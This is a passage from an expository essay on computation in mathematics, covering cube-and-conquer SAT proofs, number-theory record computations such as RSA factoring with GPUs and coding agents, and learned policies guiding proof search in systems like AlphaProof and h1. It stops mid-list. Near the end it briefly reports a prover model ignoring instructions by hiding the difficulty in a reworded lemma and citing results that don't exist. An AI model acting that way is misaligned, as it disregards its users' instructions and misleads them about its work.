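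On harder problems, a solver runs out of forced moves and has to guess. Cube-and-conquer divides up the guesses. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used it in 2016 on Pythagorean triples, which are positive whole numbers with a^2 + b^2 = c^2, such as 3, 4 and 5. They showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue with no triple in a single colour, but those from 1 to 7,825 can't.

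The researchers first wrote the problem as a SAT formula, with one variable for each number and two clauses for each triple, one to forbid all red and one to forbid all blue. They then simplified it by dropping any triple containing a number that belongs to no other triple. Such a number can be coloured last, with whichever colour stops all three from matching. Dropping a triple may leave other numbers with only one triple, and repeating the step reduced the problem to 3,745 numbers. Because red and blue are interchangeable, they could also fix the colour of one number, 2,520, which halved the remaining work.

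In the cube phase, a program called a look-ahead solver splits the problem by guessing the colour of one number at a time. To choose the number, it tries both colours for many candidates, works out which other colours each guess forces, and picks a number for which both guesses greatly simplify the formula. Each guess leaves a smaller problem, which the solver splits in the same way until the pieces look easy. The list of guesses that defines a piece is called a cube. This phase produced about a million cubes, compared with more than 10^1,127 possible colourings of the 3,745 numbers.

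In the conquer phase, ordinary SAT solvers work on the cubes in parallel. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. The solvers record these clauses, so a separate program can check each one and confirm that the cubes cover every case.

The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. Heule and his colleagues say that splitting rules designed for this problem made that possible. A learned policy might choose even better splits. The full proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, but a 68-gigabyte compressed version is enough to reconstruct it.

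Heule then used the method to show that Schur number five is 160. This is the largest n for which the numbers 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that a, b and a + b never all have the same colour. Any colouring that uses all five colours has 120 versions that differ only in which colour is which, so he fixed some colours at the start to avoid repeating work. For example, 1 and 2 can't have the same colour, because 1 + 1 = 2, so the search can assign them two particular colours. The proof that 161 is impossible takes up about two petabytes, and a formally verified program checked all of it.

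The number of candidates is a poor predictor of how long these proofs are. The Schur problem has about 10^112 colourings, far fewer than the Pythagorean one, but its proof is ten times as long. Whether R(5,5) is 43 can also be written as a SAT formula, with 903 variables and about 1.9 million clauses. This formula has fewer variables than the simplified Pythagorean one, but nobody has come close to solving it.

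Ramsey numbers are hard for solvers partly because few choices are forced until late in the search. In a Pythagorean triple, two red numbers force the third to be blue. But five people form ten pairs, and nine must match before the tenth is forced. The solver also repeats work on patterns that differ only in how the people are labelled. Some researchers have combined solvers with computer algebra to remove these duplicates, and Radziszowski's survey reports that this gave checkable proofs of R(3,8) = 28 and R(3,9) = 36.

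### Whether R(5,5) needs a long proof

Nobody has proved that finding R(5,5) takes a lot of computation, and lower bounds on running time don't apply to a single number. Pavel Pudlák proved in 2012 that resolution proofs of a general form of Ramsey's theorem, for R(k,k), must be exponentially long as k grows. But the halving argument of Erdős and Szekeres proves the theorem in a paragraph, so long resolution proofs don't imply that every proof is long.

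The small cases also suggest that ideas can replace a lot of computation. A short argument settled R(4,4), although checking every pattern would still be infeasible today. For R(5,5) ≤ 46, one identity reduced about 10^17 patterns to a few hundred thousand. Angeltveit and McKay think that lowering the bound further will take new theory, because their method would need too much computer time. The 80 processor-years of computation therefore reflect how good the pruning was in 2024, and an AI that found a better identity could reduce that figure.

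Such an idea may not exist. If R(5,5) is 43, the only reason may be that every one of the 10^272 patterns happens to contain a forbidden group, and even the shortest proof might then have to go through a huge number of cases. Erdős liked to imagine aliens who threatened to destroy the Earth unless we told them R(5,5). He thought we should put all our computers and mathematicians to work on it, but that if the aliens asked for R(6,6), we should try to destroy them instead. The joke depends on R(6,6) being out of reach for any effort we could make. That is plausible with current methods, but no theorem supports it.

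## Record computations in number theory

Angeltveit and McKay used 80 years of processor time to lower the upper bound on R(5,5) by two. Number theory has several similar projects, and people measure their progress almost entirely in machine time. Their records go back decades, so we can ask how much of the progress came from faster machines and how much from better ideas.

The factoring record in the table is current to 1 December 2026 and the others to late 2025. A GPU is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units, originally designed for graphics and now the main hardware for AI. A GPU-year is one GPU running for a year, and a core-year is one core of an ordinary processor running for a year.

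| Computation | Record | Date | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a challenge number | 896 bits | September 2026 | Up to 2,048 GPUs for 10 days, about 30 GPU-years |
| Largest known prime | 2^136,279,841 − 1, with 41,024,320 digits | October 2024 | Thousands of rented GPUs, about a year of searching |
| Digits of pi | 314 trillion | November 2025 | One server with two 192-core processors, 110 days |
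| Goldbach's conjecture | Every even number from 4 to 4 × 10^18 | 2012 | Ordinary computers, several hundred core-years |
| Zeros of the zeta function | The first 12.4 trillion | 2020 | Computer clusters, several million core-hours |

### How to factor a large number

RSA encryption relies on the fact that anyone can multiply two large primes, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a factoring challenge.

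The best published method for factoring numbers this large is the number field sieve. It extends an older idea, which can be illustrated by factoring 1,649. Dividing 41^2 and 43^2 by 1,649 leaves remainders of 32 and 200. Neither is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80^2. Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, the squares of 114 and 80 leave the same remainder, so 1,649 divides 114^2 − 80^2, which is 34 × 194. Euclid's algorithm then shows that 34 and 1,649 share the divisor 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

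Most of the computation in factoring a number with hundreds of digits goes into finding enough remainders that split into small primes, as 32 and 200 do. Thousands of machines can share this step, called sieving, without communicating. A second step uses linear algebra on an enormous table to find which remainders multiply to a square. The number field sieve begins by choosing a polynomial that keeps the numbers small, so that more of them split.

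### Two records in 16 days

The 829-bit number RSA-250 held the factoring record from February 2020. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the computation took about 2,700 core-years, including 2,450 for sieving, and ran on tens of thousands of machines over a few months.

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit divisor of the 862-bit number RSA-260. He joked that he had used pencil and paper. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had apparently used no AI and had presumably tried primes at random. Random guessing would have been hopeless, because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits.

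Lu published his actual method six days later. He used the number field sieve and an existing open-source program, CADO-NFS, with the heavy parts moved to GPUs. Cognition's Devin coding agents helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. kjfriedo summarises the figures in Slovak in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Choosing the polynomial took 643 GPU-days, sieving 3,813 and linear algebra 467. Sieving produced 8.3 billion distinct relations, equivalent to the remainders 32 and 200 above, and the final table had about 656 million rows. The main computation took about two weeks. Lu estimated that it would cost about $414,000 at a market price of $3.50 per GPU-hour, though he ran it on spare capacity.

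Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 on 19 September and lists its two prime factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). The Japanese-language article *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) explains that Claude moved CADO-NFS to GPUs and managed the computation as a low-priority job that ran when Anthropic's machines were not needed for more urgent work. The job could use up to 2,048 GPUs, but it took 30 GPU-years over ten days, an average of about 1,100 GPUs.

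According to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), Lu factored RSA-270 in November. RSA-270 and RSA-896 both have 270 decimal digits, but RSA-270 is one bit shorter, at 895 bits, so Weis kept the record.

### How much harder 896 bits is than 829

The number of steps the number field sieve takes to factor N is roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

For an 829-bit N, ln N is about 575 and the exponent is 54.84. For an 896-bit N, ln N is about 621 and the exponent is 56.74. The difference is 1.90, and e^1.90 is about 6.7, so the larger number takes roughly 6.7 times as much work as the smaller one. If both were factored by dividing by every candidate up to √N, the larger would take 12 billion times as much work.

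The formula leaves out lower-order terms, but it agrees fairly well with other evidence. It implies that factoring an 862-bit number is about 2.6 times as hard as factoring an 829-bit one. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped to factor RSA-250, told Scientific American to expect it to be about three times as hard. The formula also implies that 896 bits is 2.6 times as hard as 862, and Weis used 2.2 times as many GPU-years as Lu, possibly on different GPUs.

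For years the running-time formula rested on unproved assumptions. According to Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger, quoted in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), AI-generated papers from Google Research have now proved it without them. The proof covers only this algorithm. Nobody has proved that factoring requires so many steps, and Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm would need far fewer on a large enough quantum computer. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes speculation in late November that an AI company had a fast factoring method for ordinary computers, but no such method had appeared by 1 December.

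### Hardware, algorithms and engineering

If RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years, the formula gives about 18,000 for RSA-896. Weis needed 30 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of about 600 of the processor cores used in 2020. The same calculation for Lu gives about 520. These ratios reflect both the GPU's extra arithmetic and the quality of the new code, which are hard to separate because the GPUs would have been useless for this job without the code. Lu estimates that his version made sieving about ten times more efficient than the best publicly known methods.

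Both records depended heavily on an old factoring algorithm, and neither used a new one. In July 2026, Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* project used 64 GPUs to factor a 512-bit challenge number with the quadratic sieve, the predecessor of the number field sieve. This took about 700 GPU-hours, or 11 hours of elapsed time. The first team to factor the same number, in 1999, used the better algorithm, the number field sieve, and needed about seven months. Hardware can therefore make up for an inferior method at 512 bits. But the quadratic sieve's running time grows like exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)), which is about 40 million times larger at 896 bits than at 512. Extrapolating roughly from this, the Paderborn program would need three million GPU-years to factor RSA-896, compared with 30 for Weis's computation.

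*Factorization of RSA-130* (1996) reports that factoring RSA-130 with the number field sieve took only a fraction of the computer time that the quadratic sieve had needed for a number one digit shorter.

Better software can also make a computation much faster on the same machine. Stamm-Wilbrandt factored a 100-digit number in an hour and a half with one program and in under eight minutes with CADO-NFS, on the same six-core processor. The first program ran sequentially while CADO-NFS used twelve threads, so much of the speedup probably came from using all six cores.

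The timing of the 2026 records suggests that engineering labour had been the scarcest input. Data-centre GPUs had been common for years, the algorithm dated from around 1990, and Thomé considered RSA-260 "certainly feasible". Yet the record stood for six years, until two people with coding agents and access to idle GPUs factored three larger numbers in about three months. The agents weren't the only reason, since Lu already had experience searching for divisors of huge numbers, but agents are good at the tedious work of moving a large, fragile program to new hardware.

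That gain comes mostly from a single jump. Once the code runs well on GPUs, the next record again depends on the size of the budget, and doubling the computation adds only about 25 bits to the size of the number that can be factored. A 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or five months on 2,048 GPUs, if the linear algebra scales that well. For the 2,048-bit keys in common use, *Is RSA broken?* extrapolates to about 10^12 GPU-years.

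Better methods can still change these figures. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys. Unlike the September records, this gain came from a better method.

### Large primes and digits of pi

The largest known primes are nearly always Mersenne primes, which have the form 2^p − 1. Numbers of this form are unusually easy to check for primality with a test that Derrick Lehmer published in 1930, based on work by Édouard Lucas. The test starts with 4, then repeatedly squares, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder on division by 2^p − 1. For an odd prime p, 2^p − 1 is prime exactly if the result after p − 2 rounds is 0. For p = 5 the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0, so 31 is prime.

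For the record prime, the test takes about 136 million rounds on numbers of 41 million digits. Each round needs the result of the one before, so a thousand machines can't split the rounds between them and can only test different exponents. Luke Durant, a former NVIDIA engineer, tested different exponents on rented GPUs in 17 countries and found the record prime almost six years after the previous one.

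Testing whether the Mersenne number 2^p − 1 is prime takes a little more than p^2 steps, and testing every prime exponent up to p takes about p^3. Doubling the largest exponent searched therefore takes about eight times the computation. The usual heuristic predicts that each doubling will yield fewer than two new Mersenne primes on average, so a faster machine leads to very few additional discoveries.

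Records for pi are easier to extend, because computing twice as many digits takes only slightly more than twice the work. Recent records all use a formula that David and Gregory Chudnovsky published in the late 1980s, in which each term adds about 14 digits. In 2022 Emma Haruka Iwao of Google computed 100 trillion digits in 158 days. In 2025 the website StorageReview computed 314 trillion in 110 days, about 4.5 times as many digits per day. The formula was the same, so the gain came from better hardware and software, above all faster storage, because the intermediate numbers are far too large to fit in memory.

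In 1995 David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe found a formula that gives a digit of pi in base 16 without computing the earlier digits. Reaching the nth digit still takes slightly more than n steps, so the formula is not the kind of shortcut that Rule 30 lacks, but it saves memory. Record-setters use it to check their last digits. As with Rule 30, no number of computed digits can show whether every digit of pi occurs equally often in the long run.

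### Checking Goldbach's conjecture

To check that an even number N is the sum of two primes, as Goldbach's conjecture predicts, a program tries small primes p until N − p is also prime. This nearly always works quickly. Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18, and the smaller prime never had to exceed 9,781. Most of the computation went into generating the primes. As with the Collatz conjecture, doubling the range takes about twice the work.

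The weak Goldbach conjecture is that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Ivan Vinogradov proved this in 1937 for all large enough odd numbers, but by 2002 the proof still covered only those above roughly 10^1346, which left too many smaller cases for any computer to check. In 2013 Harald Helfgott lowered the threshold to 10^27, and a computer check of the smaller cases became part of the proof.

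Checking each odd number up to 10^27 would still have been infeasible, so Helfgott and David Platt built a ladder of primes, with consecutive primes less than 4 × 10^18 apart. Subtracting a suitable ladder prime from an odd number leaves an even number in the range already checked, so that even number is the sum of two primes. About 250 million well-spaced primes are enough to reach 10^27, and the ladder went well beyond that. The proof needed this computation, which was feasible only because Helfgott had reduced the threshold by a factor of more than 10^1300, far more than any improvement in hardware could have made up for.

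### Trillions of zeros and one theorem

The zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... to complex numbers s, and its zeros determine how the primes deviate from their average density. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros, apart from those at the negative even numbers, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane.

A computer can check the Riemann hypothesis exactly up to any given height. On the critical line, a simple adjustment makes the zeta function real-valued, so each change of sign marks a zero. A separate formula estimates the number of zeros up to height T, on the line or off it, as (T/2π)(ln(T/2π) − 1) + 7/8. At T = 100 this is 29.002, and a program finds 29 changes of sign, so all the zeros up to that height are on the line. Alan Turing showed in 1953 how to make the comparison rigorous when the formula is less exact.

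Platt and Tim Trudgian used this approach up to height 3 × 10^12. Evaluating the function one point at a time at that height takes about 690,000 terms per point, but Andrew Odlyzko and Arnold Schönhage had shown in the 1980s how to evaluate many nearby points together with far less computation. Here too, a better algorithm saved more computing time than several generations of better hardware could have.

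Checking 12.4 trillion zeros of the zeta function did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because a pattern can hold in every tested case and still fail later. For example, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is too high for every x anyone has tested, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The first such x is probably near 10^316. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026 covers every zero, so nobody needs to check greater heights to test it.

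The proof also replaces some results that depended on the checks. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by less than √x × ln x/(8π) for all x from 2,657 on. Jan Büthe had shown that checking zeros up to a given height guarantees this bound up to a corresponding x, and Platt and Trudgian's computation guaranteed it up to about x = 2 × 10^25. The proof removes that upper limit. Because it also covers the generalized hypothesis, Helfgott's argument no longer needs Platt's separate checks of related functions. Helfgott's small cases still need the ladder and the Goldbach check.

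Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would leave a use for computing the zeta function's nontrivial zeros, because it would show that they all lie on a line but not where on the line. At x = 10^24, it would guarantee that the logarithmic integral estimates the number of primes up to x to within about 2.2 trillion, while the actual error is about 17 billion. Platt's method of finding the exact count uses the positions of billions of zeros. Researchers also used a list of zeros to locate a region near 10^316 where the count probably exceeds the estimate, instead of falling below it as usual. The gaps between zeros seem to follow the same statistics as the gaps between energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. Odlyzko's computations support this pattern, which the Riemann hypothesis doesn't explain.

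### How far hardware sets the pace

When the algorithm is fixed and the code is well tuned, the speed of these record computations depends almost entirely on hardware. A more intelligent AI using the same algorithm must still run all 136 million rounds of a Mersenne test. It can improve the code, as in September 2026, or find a better algorithm, which over the long run has mattered more for factoring and zeta zeros. No theorem rules out further improvements of either kind, apart from limits such as the time it takes to write down the digits of pi.

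Very little mathematical research depends on the next record. Factoring records help keep recommended key sizes up to date, according to Nadia Heninger, a member of the RSA-250 team, in SciTechDaily. Pi records mostly test computers. Record computations are most clearly useful to pure mathematics in proofs like Helfgott's, which use theory for all sufficiently large numbers and a computer to check the rest. A better argument can leave fewer numbers to check, which can save more computer time than a faster machine would.

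## How learned intuition shrinks a search

A trained model, like a better argument, can reduce the number of cases a search must check. It predicts which steps are likely to help, much as a chess player considers only a few of the legal moves.

The branching factor of a search is the number of options at each step, which averages about 35 in chess and 250 in Go. With b options at each of d steps, there are b^d paths, so a 20-step proof with 100 options a step is one of 10^40 paths. At 10^18 paths a second, trying them all would take about 300 trillion years.

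A guided search examines only part of this space, called its effective search space. If it examines N positions to find a solution d steps deep, its effective branching factor is N^(1/d). An unguided search with that branching factor would take about as much work. Lowering the effective branching factor from 100 to 10 in a 20-step proof divides the work by 10^20.

### A guarantee for guided search

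The guidance usually comes from a policy, a learned rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) uses path probabilities to put an upper bound on how long a search can take. Its algorithm, Levin tree search, expands one position at a time, always choosing the one with the lowest ratio of depth to path probability. Expanding a position means testing whether it is a solution and, if not, listing the positions one step further on. If a solution is d steps deep and the policy gives its path probability p, the algorithm needs at most about d/p expansions to find it.

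To prove this, let c be the solution's ratio of depth to probability. Every position expanded before the solution has a ratio of at most c, so each explored branch ends at a depth of at most c times the probability of its last position. The probabilities of these last positions add up to at most 1, because each position divides its probability among the positions that follow it. The branches therefore contain at most c positions in total.

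If the search always expanded the most probable position, it could enter a useless branch in which every later step is certain and follow it forever. Dividing depth by probability prevents this because the branch's score worsens as it gets longer.

If a policy gives each right step of the 20-step proof a probability of one half, the whole path has a probability of 1/2^20, or about one in a million. The search then needs at most about 2 × 10^7 expansions instead of 10^40, and the effective branching factor falls from 100 to about 2.3. Each expansion involves running a neural network, but at 1,000 expansions a second the search would take at most about six hours.

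The table gives the bound for other probabilities and lengths.

| Probability of each right step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10^21 | 10^102 | 2 × 10^202 |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10^7 | 10^32 | 3 × 10^62 |
| 0.9 | 165 | 3.8 million | 2.8 × 10^11 |
| 0.99 | 24 | 273 | 1,493 |

A better policy helps greatly, but for any fixed probability below 1 the bound still grows exponentially with the length of the proof. No search algorithm that uses the policy can avoid this in general. Orseau and Lelis (2021) proved in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* that for every policy and every search algorithm, on some trees the search must do nearly as much work as the upper bound allows. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) gives the example of a policy that assigns equal probability to both options at every step. At a depth of 20, the lower bound is about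 999,000 positions, almost the whole tree.

Running a language model many times from scratch is closer to another method that Orseau and colleagues analyse, which samples whole paths from the policy. The expected number of attempts depends on the total probability of all the solutions. If a theorem has a thousand different proofs and the policy gives each a probability of one in a million, finding one should take about a thousand attempts on average.

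### Chess, Go and Hex

Games provided the first strong evidence that learned guidance could replace much of the search. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the professional Go player Fan Hui in 2015, used a policy network to suggest moves and a second neural network to estimate who was winning, so it didn't have to play every line to the end. In that match it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's Deep Blue had in its 1997 chess match against Garry Kasparov.

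AlphaZero, a successor that learned by playing against itself, examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games of their 1,000-game match and lost six. The difference in positions examined overstates how much computation AlphaZero saved, because its network did far more arithmetic per position and ran on specialised chips.

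In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how training and search trade off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training reduced the search computation needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until the search examined just one position.

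The training needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column. The number of ways to fill the board with black, white and empty cells grows much faster, by about 129 million times from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, so the networks must have learned patterns that apply to huge numbers of positions. Even so, the training needed grew exponentially with the board's width.

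### AlphaProof

Theorem proving is harder to search than a board game because a step can be any text that the proof checker accepts. According to the paper *Peano*, the early programs that followed the Logic Theorist, a proof-finding program from 1956, could find only trivial proofs without guidance, even in propositional logic.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that reads the current state of a proof (the known facts and the goals still to prove). The network outputs candidate tactics, which are commands for small proof steps, and an estimate of how many steps remain. Lean runs each tactic, and the search discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. The search then favours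 tactics that have a high probability, seem to leave few steps and haven't been tried often. It samples more tactics at states it visits often, so it can also try unlikely ones.

Without an estimate of the remaining steps, a proof attempt gives no sign of progress until it succeeds. Orseau and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods AlphaZero uses, turns into uniform search when the only reward comes at the end.

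AlphaProof also splits a goal into separate parts where it can, and gives priority to the part that looks hardest. Splitting can reduce the search far more than a modest improvement in the policy can. With a probability of one half per step, the bound for a 200-step proof is 3 × 10^62 expansions. If the proof consists of ten independent lemmas of 20 steps each, the bound is about 2 × 10^8, because the expansions needed for each lemma are added rather than multiplied. The difficulty is then finding the right ten lemmas.

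AlphaProof's network first learned from general text and code, then from about 300,000 steps of human-written Lean proofs. For the main training, a language model translated about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from the successful attempts. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could try to disprove it.

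As training went on, AlphaProof needed much less search. The final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 simulations, or passes through the search tree. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more simulations.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training while it tries to solve them. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof trains on these together with the original. The table shows results on 258 past IMO problems and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Neither set includes IMO-style plane geometry. A TPU-day is one day of computation on one TPU, a Google chip designed for AI.

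| Average computation per problem | Method | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long solved only about 11% more of the problems. Training on variants solved many that search had missed, but it used at least a hundred times as much computation as the longest search. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the variants rather than the extra computation.

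The gains were also uneven across subjects. With training on variants, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the IMO problems in number theory and algebra but only a fifth of those in combinatorics. At the 2024 IMO, it solved three of the five problems it attempted, after two to three days of such training for each. The two it missed were both in combinatorics.

### Systems from 2026

By 2026, general-purpose language models could do much of what AlphaProof had done by search. Several systems still combined language models with search. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, which adds Monte Carlo tree search and informal reasoning to a model trained for proof search. Another system, Seed-Prover 1.5, uses a model trained to call tools such as Lean on its own, and it solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems from 2025.

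Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus has a language model write a proof sketch, a Lean file in which some lemmas don't have proofs yet. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a problem of Erdős and others. The problem concerns the sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question was whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N for all large N.

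The model guessed that they don't and wrote a sketch with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them but not the fourth, which contained the main difficulty. The model then broke up the fourth lemma using the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 nearly coincide, and after a few more edits AlphaProof proved everything.

The full version of Nexus runs many such attempts and keeps a shared collection of sketches. Lean can only accept or reject a finished proof, so a cheaper language model compares unfinished sketches and rates how promising they are. This version solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested simpler versions on the same nine. A basic version, in which a language model just revises its proof in response to Lean's error messages, also solved all nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof's tree search on its own solved none. The basic version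 also solved none when it used smaller language models, so its success must have depended on the larger model.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) took this further with a loop that imposes no search structure. A language model edits a Lean file, receives any errors after each edit and can look things up in Mathlib. If a checker rejects the finished file, the model summarises what it has learned and continues. With GPT-5.5, the loop solved 670 of 672 past Putnam problems. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78, compared with AlphaProof's 50. It also solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO.

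These systems still search, but much of the search now happens in the model's reasoning. When Moalla and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro reason at greater length before each step, it solved 99 of 100 Putnam problems instead of 89 and submitted far fewer attempts to Lean. Some successful runs were still very long, and one accepted proof had 7,124 lines. If a policy got each line right with probability 0.99 and could never correct a mistake, its chance of writing that proof in one attempt would be about 1 in 10^31.

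Feedback is therefore essential, and its form matters. With the same model and budget, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while an older system that rewrote the whole proof after each round of errors solved 18. Without its tools for looking up results and testing fragments, h1 solved 49.

Continuing one attempt can also work better than starting again. On five Erdős problems, single long attempts with h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time, while groups of three attempts by the basic version of Nexus cost more and succeeded 75.4% of the time. This is probably because a system can use its earlier failures when it continues an attempt, whereas a fresh attempt starts with the same probabilities as before. With larger budgets, though, repeated h1 attempts succeeded more often than a single one.

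The largest known search used many agents at once. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company had also used the same internal model on the other unsolved Millennium Prize problems. According to OpenAI, the agents worked in groups whose members could communicate with each other, and the successful group had about 10,000 agents. Some groups were asked for a proof and others for a disproof.

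A search can hedge by dividing its effort equally between k policies. This raises the bound on the search at most k-fold, because the combined policy gives every path at least 1/k of the probability that the best policy for that path gives it. Trying both a proof and a disproof, for example, at most doubles the work, whereas trying only the wrong one would waste all of it.

### Where the gain stops

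A policy can't help if there is no pattern to learn in which paths succeed. The probabilities it assigns to different paths add up to at most 1. If the solution is equally likely to be at the end of any of 10^40 paths, the policy assigns the right path an average probability of at most 10^−40, however much training it has had. Guessing a randomly chosen encryption key is like this, unless the cipher has a weakness.

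Guidance also shrinks a search less when the search has to rule out every alternative. To prove that one side can force a win in chess, we need only one good move for that side at each turn, but we have to consider every reply. Looking 20 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, gives about 8 × 10^30 lines of play. Even with perfect guesses about which move to try first, the standard method has to examine about 3 × 10^15 of them, so its effective branching factor falls only from 35 to about 6. AlphaZero didn't have to examine that many because it only had to play well, not prove that its moves were best. Similarly, a policy that is good at finding patterns isn't enough to prove an upper bound on R(5,5). It would have to help find a better argument or a better way to divide up the cases.

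A single improbable step can undo the benefit of good guesses everywhere else. If 19 steps of a 20-step proof each have probability one half but the other has probability one in a trillion, the bound rises from 2 × 10^7 to 10^19. Tsoukalas and colleagues found signs of this in the problems that Nexus failed to solve. It often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that was a slight rewording of the original problem, even when instructed not to. Other sketches relied on supposedly known results that didn't exist. Boolos's curious inference is a similar case, since researchers had to supply the key definitions to the automated provers.

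A step that is improbable under one policy may be likely under another, because its probability depends on what the policy has learned. AlphaProof failed to prove one lemma directly, but the near-coincidence of powers of 3 and 4 made it provable.

The worst cases remain hard however a prover is trained. In *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) explain that learned provers succeed because the theorems people give them reuse the same definitions and patterns of proof, and so aren't a random sample of all statements. Sonoda and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a learned prover's success rate falls short of the best possible by at most twice the average number of steps it takes, multiplied by the largest error in its estimates of how promising each step is. With 20 steps and errors of at most 0.01, the shortfall is at most 40 percentage points.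 With 200 steps and the same errors, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

This guarantee applies only to the kinds of proof states that appear in training, and covering them can take a great deal of data. If the states vary in 20 independent ways, halving one part of the error takes about a million times as many examples.

A search guided by a learned policy is still subject to lower bounds on proof length, such as the one for resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle. Even with a perfect policy, the search has to write out the proof, so it can't take fewer steps than the shortest proof has.

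### Whether training only moves the cost

One objection is that a policy only moves computation from the search into training. AlphaProof's training did take a lot of computation. Translating the problems into Lean took about 100,000 TPU-days and the main training about 80,000 more, which is about 10^25 operations in total at roughly 10^15 operations a second for each chip.

But a single blind search through 10^40 paths would take at least 10^15 times as much computation as training did, so training can't have consisted of doing such searches in advance. AlphaProof began with problems it could already solve and used what it learned to solve harder ones. This worked because many problems have similar proofs. Training reduced the total computation by finding structure that makes such searches unnecessary.

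Whether the reduction in search justifies the compute used for training depends on how many problems benefit from it. If AlphaProof had worked only on the 258 IMO problems, its training would have taken about 700 TPU-days per problem. Over a million problems, it would have taken about four TPU-hours each. The training compute for the general-purpose models in h1 is spread over far more tasks, because people also use them for many things besides mathematics.

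Jones's measurements allow a rough estimate of when extra training reduces total computation. In Hex, ten times as much training reduced the computation needed for search by a factor of about 15. If the original training used as much computation as searching for answers to a million problems, the extra training would reduce the total only after about 9.6 million problems. For fewer problems, searching longer would use less computation. Nobody knows whether the same ratio applies to proofs.

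Training on variants of one problem, however, may help only that problem. AlphaProof used up to 500 TPU-days per problem for this training, though it could train on several problems at once. Hubert and colleagues also point out that competition problems draw on a fixed library of concepts, while research often requires new ones. When a problem needs a new theory, less of the work is shared with earlier problems, although later problems may benefit from the theory.

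## The argument that finding proofs is hard for any reasoner

Learned policies can make the search for a proof much shorter, but the philosophers Dean and Naibo argue that settling open questions will stay difficult whatever methods an AI uses. Wolfram draws a similar conclusion from computational irreducibility, which is mostly a conjecture, whereas Dean and Naibo start from established theorems. Their "basic argument" has three premises:

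1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of deciding which statements are provable accurately measures how difficult it is.
2. For many of the axiom systems that matter, this decision problem has high complexity.
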